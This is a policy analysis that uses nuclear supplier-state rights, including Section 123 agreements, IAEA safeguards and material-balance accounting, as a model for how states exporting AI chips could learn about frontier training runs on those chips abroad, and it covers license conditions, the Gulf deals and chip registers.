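# Nuclear supplier-state rights as a model for seeing AI training runs on exported chips

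## What nuclear suppliers keep after a sale, and what a chip exporter wants to know

States that export nuclear reactors and reactor fuel, called supplier states, keep legal rights over them after delivery. The buyer owns the fuel, but the supplier state can stop the buyer from passing it to a third country, refuse permission to extract plutonium from it, ask how much is left and, in rare circumstances, demand it back. The host state, which receives the fuel, accepts these terms before the first shipment. The United States attaches them to its exports under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Congress tightened in 1978.

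Accelerators, the chips built to do the arithmetic for training and running AI models, also go abroad under government license. A company can use exported accelerators in a foreign data center to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and the exporting state may know nothing about it beyond the paperwork from the original sale. Nuclear supplier states have held rights over sensitive goods sold abroad for decades, so their arrangements are a reasonable place to look for ways to learn about such training runs.

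### Why reactors and fuel come with conditions

Civilian nuclear power and nuclear weapons use the same materials. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, slightly for most power reactors and much more for a bomb. A running reactor turns part of its uranium into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can then separate from the spent fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends its strictest physical protection for as little as 2 kilograms of separated plutonium, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By then, tens of thousands of kilograms of plutonium subject to US terms had built up in spent fuel overseas.

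The main American instrument is the 123 agreement, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that the United States needs such an agreement with a country before it can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel there. The agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses exports separately, and the partner government gives a written assurance before each transfer of nuclear material.

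Section 123, which sits in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, sets nine requirements for the agreement:

1. The host state will keep safeguards on the transferred items, and on nuclear material made with them, for as long as it holds them, even if the agreement ends.
2. A host state without nuclear weapons will keep IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use nothing American, or lose further supply.
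3. The host state will not use the items, or material made with them, for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand the items and the material back if a host state without nuclear weapons detonates a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
5. The host state will not pass the items to unauthorized persons or to another country without US consent.
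6. The host state will protect the nuclear material adequately against theft and attack.
7. The host state will not enrich or reprocess the material, or alter the form of its most sensitive kinds, without prior US approval.
8. The host state will store plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance.
9. If the host state uses sensitive American technology to build a plant or make nuclear material, all these requirements apply to the result.

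A president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, but Congress must then pass a resolution approving the agreement. An agreement without an exemption can take effect after a review period unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. Kerr and Nikitin report that no exempted agreement is in force, although a 2006 act of Congress relaxed some of the requirements for India.

The most important phrase in the statute is "produced through the use of". Under it, plutonium that forms in an American-supplied reactor carries American conditions even if the uranium came from somewhere else. Officials call such material "US-obligated", and the obligation stays with it no matter who owns it. An AI counterpart, which is this report's own analogy, would attach conditions to the trained model as well as to the chips used to train it.

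### Three layers over one shipment

When an American company sells nuclear fuel to a power utility in a country without nuclear weapons, three sets of rules apply to the fuel. Discussions of nuclear trade often treat them as one.

The 123 agreement binds the two governments and gives the United States consent rights, which let it approve or refuse certain acts abroad. Any information the agreement yields goes to American agencies, but that may be very little, because Section 123 does not require partners to report how much American material they hold, where it is, or what condition it is in. The agreements generally let the United States ask for inventory figures, but GAO found that the agencies had not asked systematically.

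The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) sets common guidelines for exporters. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 48 participating governments, which follow the guidelines voluntarily and tell one another about exports they refuse. Under these guidelines, a supplier should authorize a transfer only after the recipient government gives formal assurances, and should expect the same assurances from the next recipient. Like Section 123, the NSG's *Guidelines Part 1* covers safeguards, physical protection and retransfer, which may be why people confuse the two. But the group holds no rights over the fuel and conducts no inspections. Each member government issues its own licenses and negotiates its own terms.

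IAEA safeguards use accounting and inspections to check whether a state has diverted declared nuclear material from peaceful use. In a country without nuclear weapons, a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. The host state keeps accounts and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors visit the places the state has declared. The supplier state has no general right to read these reports.

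Exporters rely heavily on this third system. They keep a "trigger list" of nuclear goods. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026) traces the name to a 1974 memorandum under which exporting a listed item "triggers" IAEA safeguards. The first two requirements of Section 123 similarly make safeguards a condition of American supply. A supplier state can therefore have some confidence about its fuel without inspecting it, because the IAEA does. No international agency inspects data centers for training runs, so a chip exporter can't rely on one in the same way.

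### What the sale of a chip leaves out

American law treats an accelerator more like a machine tool than a reactor. The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use nuclear goods, which have civilian uses outside the nuclear industry and, Kerr and Nikitin note, need no 123 agreement. It also controls accelerator exports, through its Bureau of Industry and Security. A license applicant must supply a purchase order and state the chips' total processing power, and the Bureau generally limits the license to the quantity on the order.

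Exporters must disclose more for some sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Applicants must list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are located, in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places. They must also describe how the recipient will screen its customers and limit the computing it rents out, including for AI training. They disclose all this in the application, before the chips are in use.

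Suppose a cloud company in a host state buys 10,000 accelerators under license. A year later, it rents them to a developer in a third country, who uses them remotely to train a model for three months and then downloads the result. All the accelerators are still in their racks at the location named in the license.

An exporter trying to learn about this run would want five facts. The sale gives it parts of some of them.

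| Fact wanted | What the sale shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | The buyer and, on some licenses, certain remote users | Customers who arrive later |
| Where | The recipient's site | Any later move |
| On how many chips | The number licensed | How many worked on this run |
| For how long | Nothing | Start and end dates |
| With how many operations | The chips' peak speed | How fully the run used them |

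### From chips to training compute

The last three facts fit together in a short formula. Training compute, the usual measure of a run's size, is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. Researchers count these in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, calculates it as

C = N × H × U × L

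where N is the number of chips, H the peak operations per second of each chip, U the utilization (the share of that peak the run actually achieves) and L the duration in seconds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the fleet mixes chip types, H becomes an average weighted by the number of each.

One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. Each H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilization, which gives a total of about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

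The hypothetical run on 10,000 rented chips was far larger. If the chips were H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization, the total would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run would have passed 10²⁵, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, after about 29 days. Utilization is the least certain of these figures. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research group's guide to its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, because memory and network delays keep chips well below their peak. That range puts the total between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10²⁵, which an exporter could probably accept. Not knowing the dates is a much bigger problem, because the same chips running for nine days instead of ninety would produce a tenth of the compute, and the sale record would be the same.

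Export rules express chip speed in their own unit, total processing performance (TPP). A technical note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it, in effect, as a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, which is one of the control thresholds. An H100, at 989 trillion, has a TPP of about 15,800. Dividing a TPP figure by the bit length gives H.

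A license application thus gives the exporting state N × H, the combined peak speed of the shipment, fairly directly. But peak speed depends on the number format. Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers, usually with more errors, as the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 can reach 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit speed, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. An exporter who does not know which format a developer used could therefore miscount operations by a factor of two, even before considering utilization.

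The formula also does not distinguish training from other work. Chips that answer chatbot questions for 90 days also perform an enormous number of operations. Even within a development project, the Commission counts only some of the computing. It includes the generation of private synthetic training data, even samples that are later discarded, but leaves out safety evaluations and failed experiments that only taught the staff something. A developer can apply these distinctions to its own records, but an outside government that sees only that the chips are busy cannot. The Commission expects the developer's estimate to be accurate within 30%. A second method does not rely on hardware data. For many language models, it multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, but export records do not contain these facts about the model.

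### Knowing and permitting

A government may want to know about a training run or to have the power to allow or forbid it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats these as different capacities. It defines visibility as the ability to track and assess how others develop and use advanced AI. It separates visibility from allocation, which is influence over who builds which systems, and from enforcement, which is the ability to make people comply with the rules. Control, meaning the power to permit or refuse an act, belongs with allocation and enforcement.

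To make computing power more visible, Sastry and colleagues propose measures including an international chip registry and mandatory reports from cloud providers and developers. An appendix compares computing power with uranium. But no published design appears to apply Section 123 to chips clause by clause, so any detailed mapping has to be built from the two sets of rules. Sastry and colleagues also argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. This is true of chips in a crate, but less true of utilization and running time, because the evidence for those is mostly in the data center's own logs.

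Most of the terms that Section 123 requires give the supplier control rather than information. The supplier learns nothing from the peaceful-use pledge while the host state keeps it, and does not automatically learn of a secret breach. The right of return applies only after a nuclear test or the end of safeguards, which the supplier would hear about anyway. The consent rights over transfer, reprocessing and storage are more informative, because a host state that wants permission has to describe what it plans to do, with which material and where. But the supplier learns only about acts that need consent, and only from parties that ask for it. When no request comes in, the supplier cannot tell whether nothing has happened or somebody has ignored the rule.

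Nuclear suppliers chose to control transfer, enrichment and reprocessing because those acts can bring material closer to a weapon or put it in the wrong hands. The developer in the example did not move or alter any chips. The exporting state would therefore have had no notice of the training run under consent rights copied word for word from Section 123, unless the agreement also counted remote access as a transfer.

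## Binding the recipient: treaty, export license or contract

An exporting state has a right to information about a foreign training run only if someone abroad has promised to provide it. The host government can promise this in an agreement with the exporting state, a company can agree to it as a condition of an export license, or the buyer can promise it to the seller in a private contract. Nuclear supplier states first reach an agreement with the host government, then license companies. For chips, the United States has relied mostly on licenses, and host governments have played a much smaller part.

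### How a nuclear partner becomes bound

A 123 agreement binds two governments, so it is a treaty in the everyday sense. In American law it is a "congressional-executive agreement", which both houses of Congress review but which does not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a formal treaty. The State Department negotiates it. Negotiating and concluding one takes 400 days on average, according to *Nuclear Reactor Exports 101* (Ahn and Price, 2025), a guide for the think tank Third Way.

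Kerr and Nikitin set out the steps that follow. The State Department writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the requirements of Section 123. The statement is unclassified, but Congress also receives a classified annex. The president must determine in writing that the agreement will promote US security and will not put it at unreasonable risk. If a new partner does not apply an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, the president must first report to Congress on how the agreement would serve US interests, and then wait 90 days.

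Congress reviews the agreement for 90 days of "continuous session". The first 30 are for consultation with the foreign affairs committees of both houses, and the other 60 give Congress time to vote. Weekends count, but long adjournments generally do not, and the count starts again if Congress ends its final session before the 90 days are up. If a committee does not act within 45 days, the resolution moves forward without it. The time from signature to entry into force varies widely. Singapore's agreement took about four and a half months in 2024, and Turkey's took almost eight years.

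Even then, each export needs a separate license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Getting one can take from months to more than a year, according to Ahn and Price. The Commission checks each export against criteria that largely repeat the terms of the agreement. If the Commission finds that an export fails the criteria, the president can still authorize it by executive order, after giving Congress 60 days to review the decision.

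Before each transfer of nuclear material, the host government also gives a written assurance. This ties the general terms of the agreement, which may be decades old, to that shipment. It is then harder for anyone to argue later that the material wasn't covered. The assurance also means the host government knows about the delivery in advance.

Some nuclear equipment can go abroad without a 123 agreement. The Commission may license it if the recipient accepts IAEA safeguards on the item, promises not to use it for nuclear explosives and agrees not to pass it on without US consent. Reactors and nuclear material do not qualify for this procedure.

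### Why safeguards outlast the agreement

Most 123 agreements run for 30 years, and many renew automatically or can be extended. Plutonium's most common isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If safeguards ended with the agreement, a host state could wait for it to expire, or cancel it early, and keep the plutonium free of conditions. Section 123 therefore requires safeguards for as long as the state has the material.

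Accelerators age quickly by comparison, and a ten-year-old chip is of little use for frontier training. A promise that outlived the agreement would matter more for the trained model, which its owner can copy and keep long after scrapping the chips. An exporter that wanted lasting conditions on the model would have to write them separately, because a duty tied to possession of the hardware would end once the owner no longer had it.

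### What a license can ask of a host government

For chips, the Commerce Department issues the licenses and investigates violations. The duties fall first on the exporter, then on the buyer and others who handle the chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, tells data centers to expect US controls throughout a chip's life, from import to disposal. It advises them to settle in their equipment leases who will give exporters the information and commitments that a license requires. It warns that a customer's signed statement will not outweigh other signs of a violation, and that customers in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them.

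A license condition can require a company to screen customers, keep logs, file reports or admit inspectors to its own building. It cannot require the host government to share customs records, let foreign officials into the country or change a secrecy law that prevents the company from reporting. The exporting state can use the license as an inducement, withholding it until the host government gives an assurance, but the government's commitment then comes from the assurance rather than the license.

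The alternative is to pressure the recipient government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. The Bureau also announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and might respond with import restrictions or stricter export treatment. A government may well cooperate under such a threat, but it has made no commitment to do so.

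The recipient government may also lack the means to cooperate. By December 1, Malaysia had asked Washington which companies were importing advanced Nvidia chips, so that it could stop the chips from being shipped onward (AsiaOne, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials were struggling to enforce the rules without proper records of chip customers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Nuclear-style assurances would have given the Malaysian government much of this information as each shipment was approved.

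Four of the five countries, all but Malaysia, appear in Kerr and Nikitin's list of 123 agreements. The United States negotiated the terms of nuclear trade with these four governments but set the terms for chips by itself. Talks may still follow. Within days of the rule's release, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

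### The Gulf arrangements

The closest chip equivalents to a 123 agreement are US arrangements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments launched a framework called the AI Acceleration Partnership. Under a preliminary deal, American companies could reportedly export up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year to the UAE. About 100,000 of these would go to G42, a state-linked Emirati AI firm, and the rest to US companies with data centers there.

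Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, an analysis for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected the licenses for the UAE and Saudi Arabia to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel and to require logging, auditability and a US right to inspect. Logs and audits could help establish facts that a sale record lacks, such as how long a run lasted and how many chips it used. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, however, the US and the UAE had not settled the detailed security conditions, and no comparable framework with Saudi Arabia had been publicly announced.

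In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell GB300 chips. A Reuters report in Business Recorder valued 35,000 of the chips at about $1 billion. The statement mentions partnership agreements with both countries, but the approvals depend on the two companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) suggested publicizing these requirements. Without seeing them, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 and Humain must report training runs or only where the chips are.

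Governments were involved. The UAE's ambassador credited "sustained engagement between both governments", and Saudi Arabia reportedly had to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips. But it is unclear whether the UAE or Saudi Arabia made an enforceable promise about what happens in the data centers.

An earlier arrangement in the UAE, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of 2024, is despite its name a contract between two companies, Microsoft and G42, although the US and UAE governments had a say in the negotiations. As Chavez describes it, the companies commit to obey US export law, raise security standards and prevent the diversion of technology. G42 must screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter, and if G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration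 in London. The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers, so it would not cover a training run on G42's other chips.

### Two attempts at a worldwide rule

Besides striking individual deals in the Gulf, the United States has tried to set terms for the whole world, first with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule extended license requirements for advanced chips worldwide and added controls on the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most advanced closed models. Morgan Lewis compares the system to wartime rationing. Large US cloud companies and certain allies could obtain far more computing power than other buyers, while countries under US arms embargoes would generally be refused.

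Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's legal decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the press release was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. Morgan Lewis warned data centers that this or a later administration could start enforcing the Diffusion Rule at any time.

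The announcement also created a gap in the controls on Chinese companies' operations outside China. The Commerce Department closed it with new guidance about a year later, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. It is unclear how many chips had been exported in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centers to stop using them. Under Section 123, by contrast, the conditions on earlier shipments would stay in place if the agreement lapsed. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

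A replacement had almost appeared in the spring. The Commerce Department sent a draft to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) recorded. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a plan to require US permission for virtually all exports of accelerators. On March 5, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported the thresholds from a document they had seen:

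- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the recipient would have to use software that stops them from joining a larger cluster.
- A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need government-to-government assurances.
- An installation of up to 200,000 chips could require visits from US export control officials.
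- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering a demand that the foreign country invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

This was the closest the United States had come to applying the nuclear sequence to chips in general, because a company's purchase would have depended on a promise from its government. The draft also set terms according to the size of the installation, which makes sense if the aim is to learn about large training runs. The investment condition, however, would have brought in money but no information. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, told Reuters that the rule could help against smuggling to China. But he thought its worldwide license requirements were too broad, and said they raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies.

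The government withdrew the draft on March 13. An official described it as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and the White House budget office gave no reason for the withdrawal on its website.

### Speed, durability, later owners and enforcement

| | Government agreement | Export license | Private contract |
|---|---|---|---|
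| Speed | About 400 days on average for a 123 agreement, before any license | About 90 days on average for dual-use nuclear goods | As fast as the parties can agree |
| Durability | Usually 30 years, with safeguards continuing afterward | Until the exporting state changes its rules | For the term the parties choose |
| Later owners | Conditions follow the material | US law can follow the chip | Bound only if they sign too |
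| Enforcement | Suspension of supply, demand for return | Fines, prosecution, loss of supply | Damages, often through arbitration |

Two governments need to negotiate an agreement only once, so the slowness of the process is less of a handicap than it looks. A 400-day negotiation could take longer than a generation of chips stays at the frontier, but the resulting agreement can last for many years. The UAE's nuclear agreement has been in force since 2009. An agreement on chips would have to define accelerators by a measure such as TPP, because a list of products would soon be out of date.

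Licensing has performed worst on durability. The Diffusion Rule had no practical force four months after publication, and its proposed replacement spent 15 days in review. An exporting state cannot get comparable reports on training over several years from rules that change this often. Governments can also abandon agreements, but they have to do it openly and with some damage to diplomatic relations. However, the flexibility of licensing helps when a new problem appears. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published and didn't need any other government's approval.

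On paper, a license regime can reach later owners almost as fully as nuclear law does. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the new control covers later transfers and changes of use, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. In practice, American officials have to find out that a transfer has happened, and a second-hand buyer abroad may know little about US export law. The host government is better placed to learn of transfers, but only an agreement would oblige it to look for them.

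Licenses carry the harshest penalties for companies. In July 2025 an exporter paid $140 million to settle violations that it had reason to know about. The threat of such penalties works best against companies that do business in the United States or need more American chips. A contract is weaker for the exporting state. Under the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, Microsoft would have to notice a breach and then choose to pursue G42, a partner in which it has invested $1.5 billion. An agreement between governments usually has no court to enforce it, so the supplier must rely on its ability to stop deliveries or demand the return of what it has sold.

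Treaties, export licenses and contracts can work together, as they do in nuclear trade. Chavez recommends turning the separate Gulf deals into a common international framework. For illustration, a version modeled on the nuclear sequence would start with one agreement for each host state. Before a large shipment, the host government would confirm the buyer and the site in writing and accept that the agreement applied. The license would then bind the exporter and the buyer, and the buyer's contracts would pass the duties on to cloud customers and later owners. Small shipments could go ahead on a few fixed promises, as shipments of minor nuclear equipment do. From the host government's assurance, the supplier state would learn where the chips were going and how many there were, but not who later trained a model on them or for how long, unless the agreement also required reports.

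### Reciprocity and sovereignty

Nuclear agreements bind both sides. Australia, for example, attaches conditions to the uranium it sells to the United States, and the American government has to honor them. A chip agreement on the same model could be uncomfortable for the United States, which depends on foreign suppliers for its accelerators. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest features. If supplying a key input gave a state the right to ask about training runs, Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask about runs in American data centers. US developers would resist, because the size and timing of a run are commercial secrets and may matter for national security.

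The United States could refuse reciprocity and offer something else, such as a dependable supply of chips. So far it has instead asked recipients for more. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both agreed to invest in the United States as part of their deals, and the Commerce Department said in March 2026 that it was discussing how to formalize that approach. A host state that already has to invest in the United States to get chips may be less willing to accept inspections as well.

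Host states may also see the terms as an intrusion on their sovereignty. According to Morrison Foerster, US partners and allies protested against the Diffusion Rule before the government shelved it. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted the November 2026 rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. The dispute is partly about who decides which foreign companies may build data centers in Malaysia.

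This objection applies even more strongly to licensing than to an agreement. A government can negotiate an agreement or refuse to sign it, whereas a license rule changes what companies may do on its territory without its consent. But an agreement useful for detecting training runs would require more than Malaysia has so far been asked to accept, including regular reports and perhaps visits. Governments accept comparable terms for nuclear fuel partly because most already have binding safeguards agreements with the IAEA, so an American condition adds less. Chips have no equivalent safeguards agreements, so the exporting state would have to offer the host government something it wants, which in Malaysia's case could include the list of importers.

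## Counting exported items: nuclear material balances and chip registers

In its assurance, a host government tells the supplier state how many accelerators a site should receive. That number goes out of date as chips fail, change hands or move. Uranium and plutonium stocks also change, and nuclear operators track them by recording what comes in and goes out and regularly counting what is there.

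### How a nuclear plant balances its books

An operator divides its plant into material balance areas. In each area, it can measure everything that enters or leaves and can take stock of what is inside. The accounts for an area usually cover about a year:

1. The operator starts with the opening stock, taken from the last physical count.
2. It adds receipts and any material produced in the area, such as plutonium formed in a reactor.
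3. It subtracts shipments, measured waste and other recorded losses. The result is the book stock.
4. It counts or measures everything physically present.
5. It subtracts the physical count from the book stock.

The remainder is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry based on IAEA definitions, gives the equation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

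where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the physical inventory at the end.

Fuel assemblies are separate, numbered objects, so their material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Operators of plants that process uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas expect some MUF, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to equipment. They have to calculate how much MUF measurement error could explain.

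Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a combined measurement uncertainty of 1%. That is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. Inspectors could not reliably detect the theft of enough plutonium for one bomb from the accounts alone, so they also use seals and cameras.

### How much, and how soon

The IAEA calls the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive a "significant quantity". It also sets timeliness goals for detecting the diversion of that amount. The standard values are:

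| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The timeliness goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Separated plutonium might take days or weeks, while low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment first. The IAEA can reduce its checks at some facilities if it has concluded that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) says that the agency in practice gives more weight to the quantity goal than to timeliness, and that missing either goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

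Some critics consider the quantities too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium value to about 1 kilogram. Inspectors would then have to detect much smaller losses, which is hardest at the bulk-handling plants where measurement error is already a problem.

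### Obligations as tags

A material balance shows how much uranium a plant holds, but not whose conditions apply to it. Uranium from different countries is interchangeable, and plants mix it. Supplier states therefore rely on a principle called equivalence. If 10 tonnes of Australian uranium go into a tank with 30 tonnes from elsewhere, the operator labels 10 tonnes of the mixture as Australian-obligated in its accounts, without trying to identify the original atoms.

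GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016), an audit of how the United States tracks foreign-obligated material, gives an example of how obligations can accumulate. A company mines uranium in Australia, and plants using Canadian, European and Japanese technology then process it in turn. By the time the fuel reaches an American reactor, it may carry obligations to Australia, Canada, Japan and EURATOM, the European Union's nuclear body.

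Companies can also exchange obligations without moving any material. Suppose one facility holds 100 grams of low-enriched uranium, all of it obligated, and another holds 100 grams with no obligations. If they exchange the obligations on 25 grams, the first has 75 grams of obligated uranium and the second has 25. The supplier state still has conditions on 100 grams in total. Both facilities must file matching reports with the government's database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System. Official guidance encourages exchanges between like types and quantities of material.

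GAO counted 817 exchanges between October 2003 and November 2015, nearly all by commercial facilities. Power companies often wanted uranium with particular obligations, or none, to simplify their accounts. Exchanges also avoided the cost and risk of transport. In 2014 and 2015, three exchanges preserved unobligated uranium for reactors that make tritium for American nuclear weapons, because those reactors were not allowed to use obligated fuel. Equivalence therefore keeps the same amount of material under peaceful-use conditions, but not necessarily the same atoms.

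### How a balance goes negative

A facility can assign more obligations to outgoing material than it holds. If it has 10 tonnes of Canadian-obligated uranium and ships 12 tonnes recorded as Canadian-obligated, its balance is minus 2 tonnes. All 12 tonnes exist, but the facility has recorded Canada's conditions on 2 tonnes more than it had in that category. GAO compares this to writing a check before there is enough money in the account.

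Of the 169 American facilities with obligated material, 17 had carried negative balances between reconciliations. Energy Department officials attributed six cases to business practices, such as delivering uranium with a promised obligation before the facility had obtained that obligation. They attributed the other 11 to reporting delays. A shipper had to report an exchange within one business day, but the receiver had 10 days.

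One of those 11 negative balances lasted 18 months, from February 2006 to August 2007, because the facility had assigned too many obligations to its shipments of low-enriched uranium. The balance stayed negative through three reconciliation periods, until the facility obtained enough obligated uranium through an exchange. This is the most worrying case in the audit, because reconciliation was the main control against negative balances. Yet GAO found the database generally reliable. The database ran 550 types of check for complete and properly formatted data, and 74 for agreement between shipper and receiver.

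Both responsible agencies later tightened the system. In 2017, the National Nuclear Security Administration created a report on each facility's obligations, which staff now use monthly. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules issued in 2018 and revised in 2020, the database cannot reconcile a facility's accounts until its foreign obligations balance, according to GAO's follow-up.

### A balance for accelerators

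The same arithmetic works for chips. Suppose a host state reports on a fleet of H100-class accelerators, which for simplicity forms a single balance area:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| Received | +20,000 |
| Retired | −3,000 |
| Shipped out | −1,000 |
| Book stock | 116,000 |
| Physical count | 114,800 |
| Unaccounted for | 1,200 |

Only about 1% of the book stock is missing, but 1,200 chips can do a lot of training. At 40% utilization for 90 days, they could perform

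1,200 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is more than a third of the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold. The missing chips could reach the threshold in about eight months if someone gathered them in one place with enough power and networking.

The same formula could provide a "significant quantity" for chips. If the exporter wanted to detect the diversion of enough chips to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days, the quantity would be about 3,250 H100s. A gap of 1,200 falls below that, but three host states with the same gap would together be missing 3,600, so the exporter would need to add up the gaps across countries. It would also have to update the quantity for each generation of chips, since the same run takes fewer chips when they are faster.

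Annual counts would be too slow. If the chips disappeared just after a count and went straight into a 90-day training run, the next count would come about nine months after the run ended. A quarterly count might catch the loss during the run or soon after it, but it would be expensive if people had to open every server.

The decreases in the table need as much scrutiny as the gap. If the operator had reported 4,200 retirements instead of 3,000, the accounts would balance even if it had sold the extra 1,200 chips. The IAEA can end safeguards on nuclear material that has been consumed, diluted until it has no use relevant to safeguards, or made practicably irrecoverable. It also ends them on material sent abroad once the recipient state has assumed responsibility for it. A chip register could likewise require proof of destruction for the 3,000 retired chips and confirmation from the recipient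 for the 1,000 shipped out.

### Where chips are easier and harder to count

Chips are discrete objects with serial numbers, so a careful count has no measurement uncertainty, unlike a measurement of plutonium in solution. A register could begin with the production records of the few companies that design advanced accelerators. Conditions could be attached to each chip individually, so there would be little need for the equivalence rules and exchanges used for nuclear material.

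Repairs are an exception. If the maker replaces a broken accelerator, the register has to transfer the conditions to the replacement and keep the old chip listed until someone confirms its destruction. Otherwise, a refurbished chip could return to the market under a serial number that the register lists as destroyed. Late reports could also produce the chip equivalent of a negative balance, where a data center appears to have shipped more accelerators than it received.

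The number of records in a chip register looks manageable. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H200, by the end of 2025. The American nuclear database processes about a million transactions a year from roughly 420 organizations, and it cost about $4 million a year at the time of GAO's audit. Getting foreign owners and resellers to report honestly would be much harder than storing the data.

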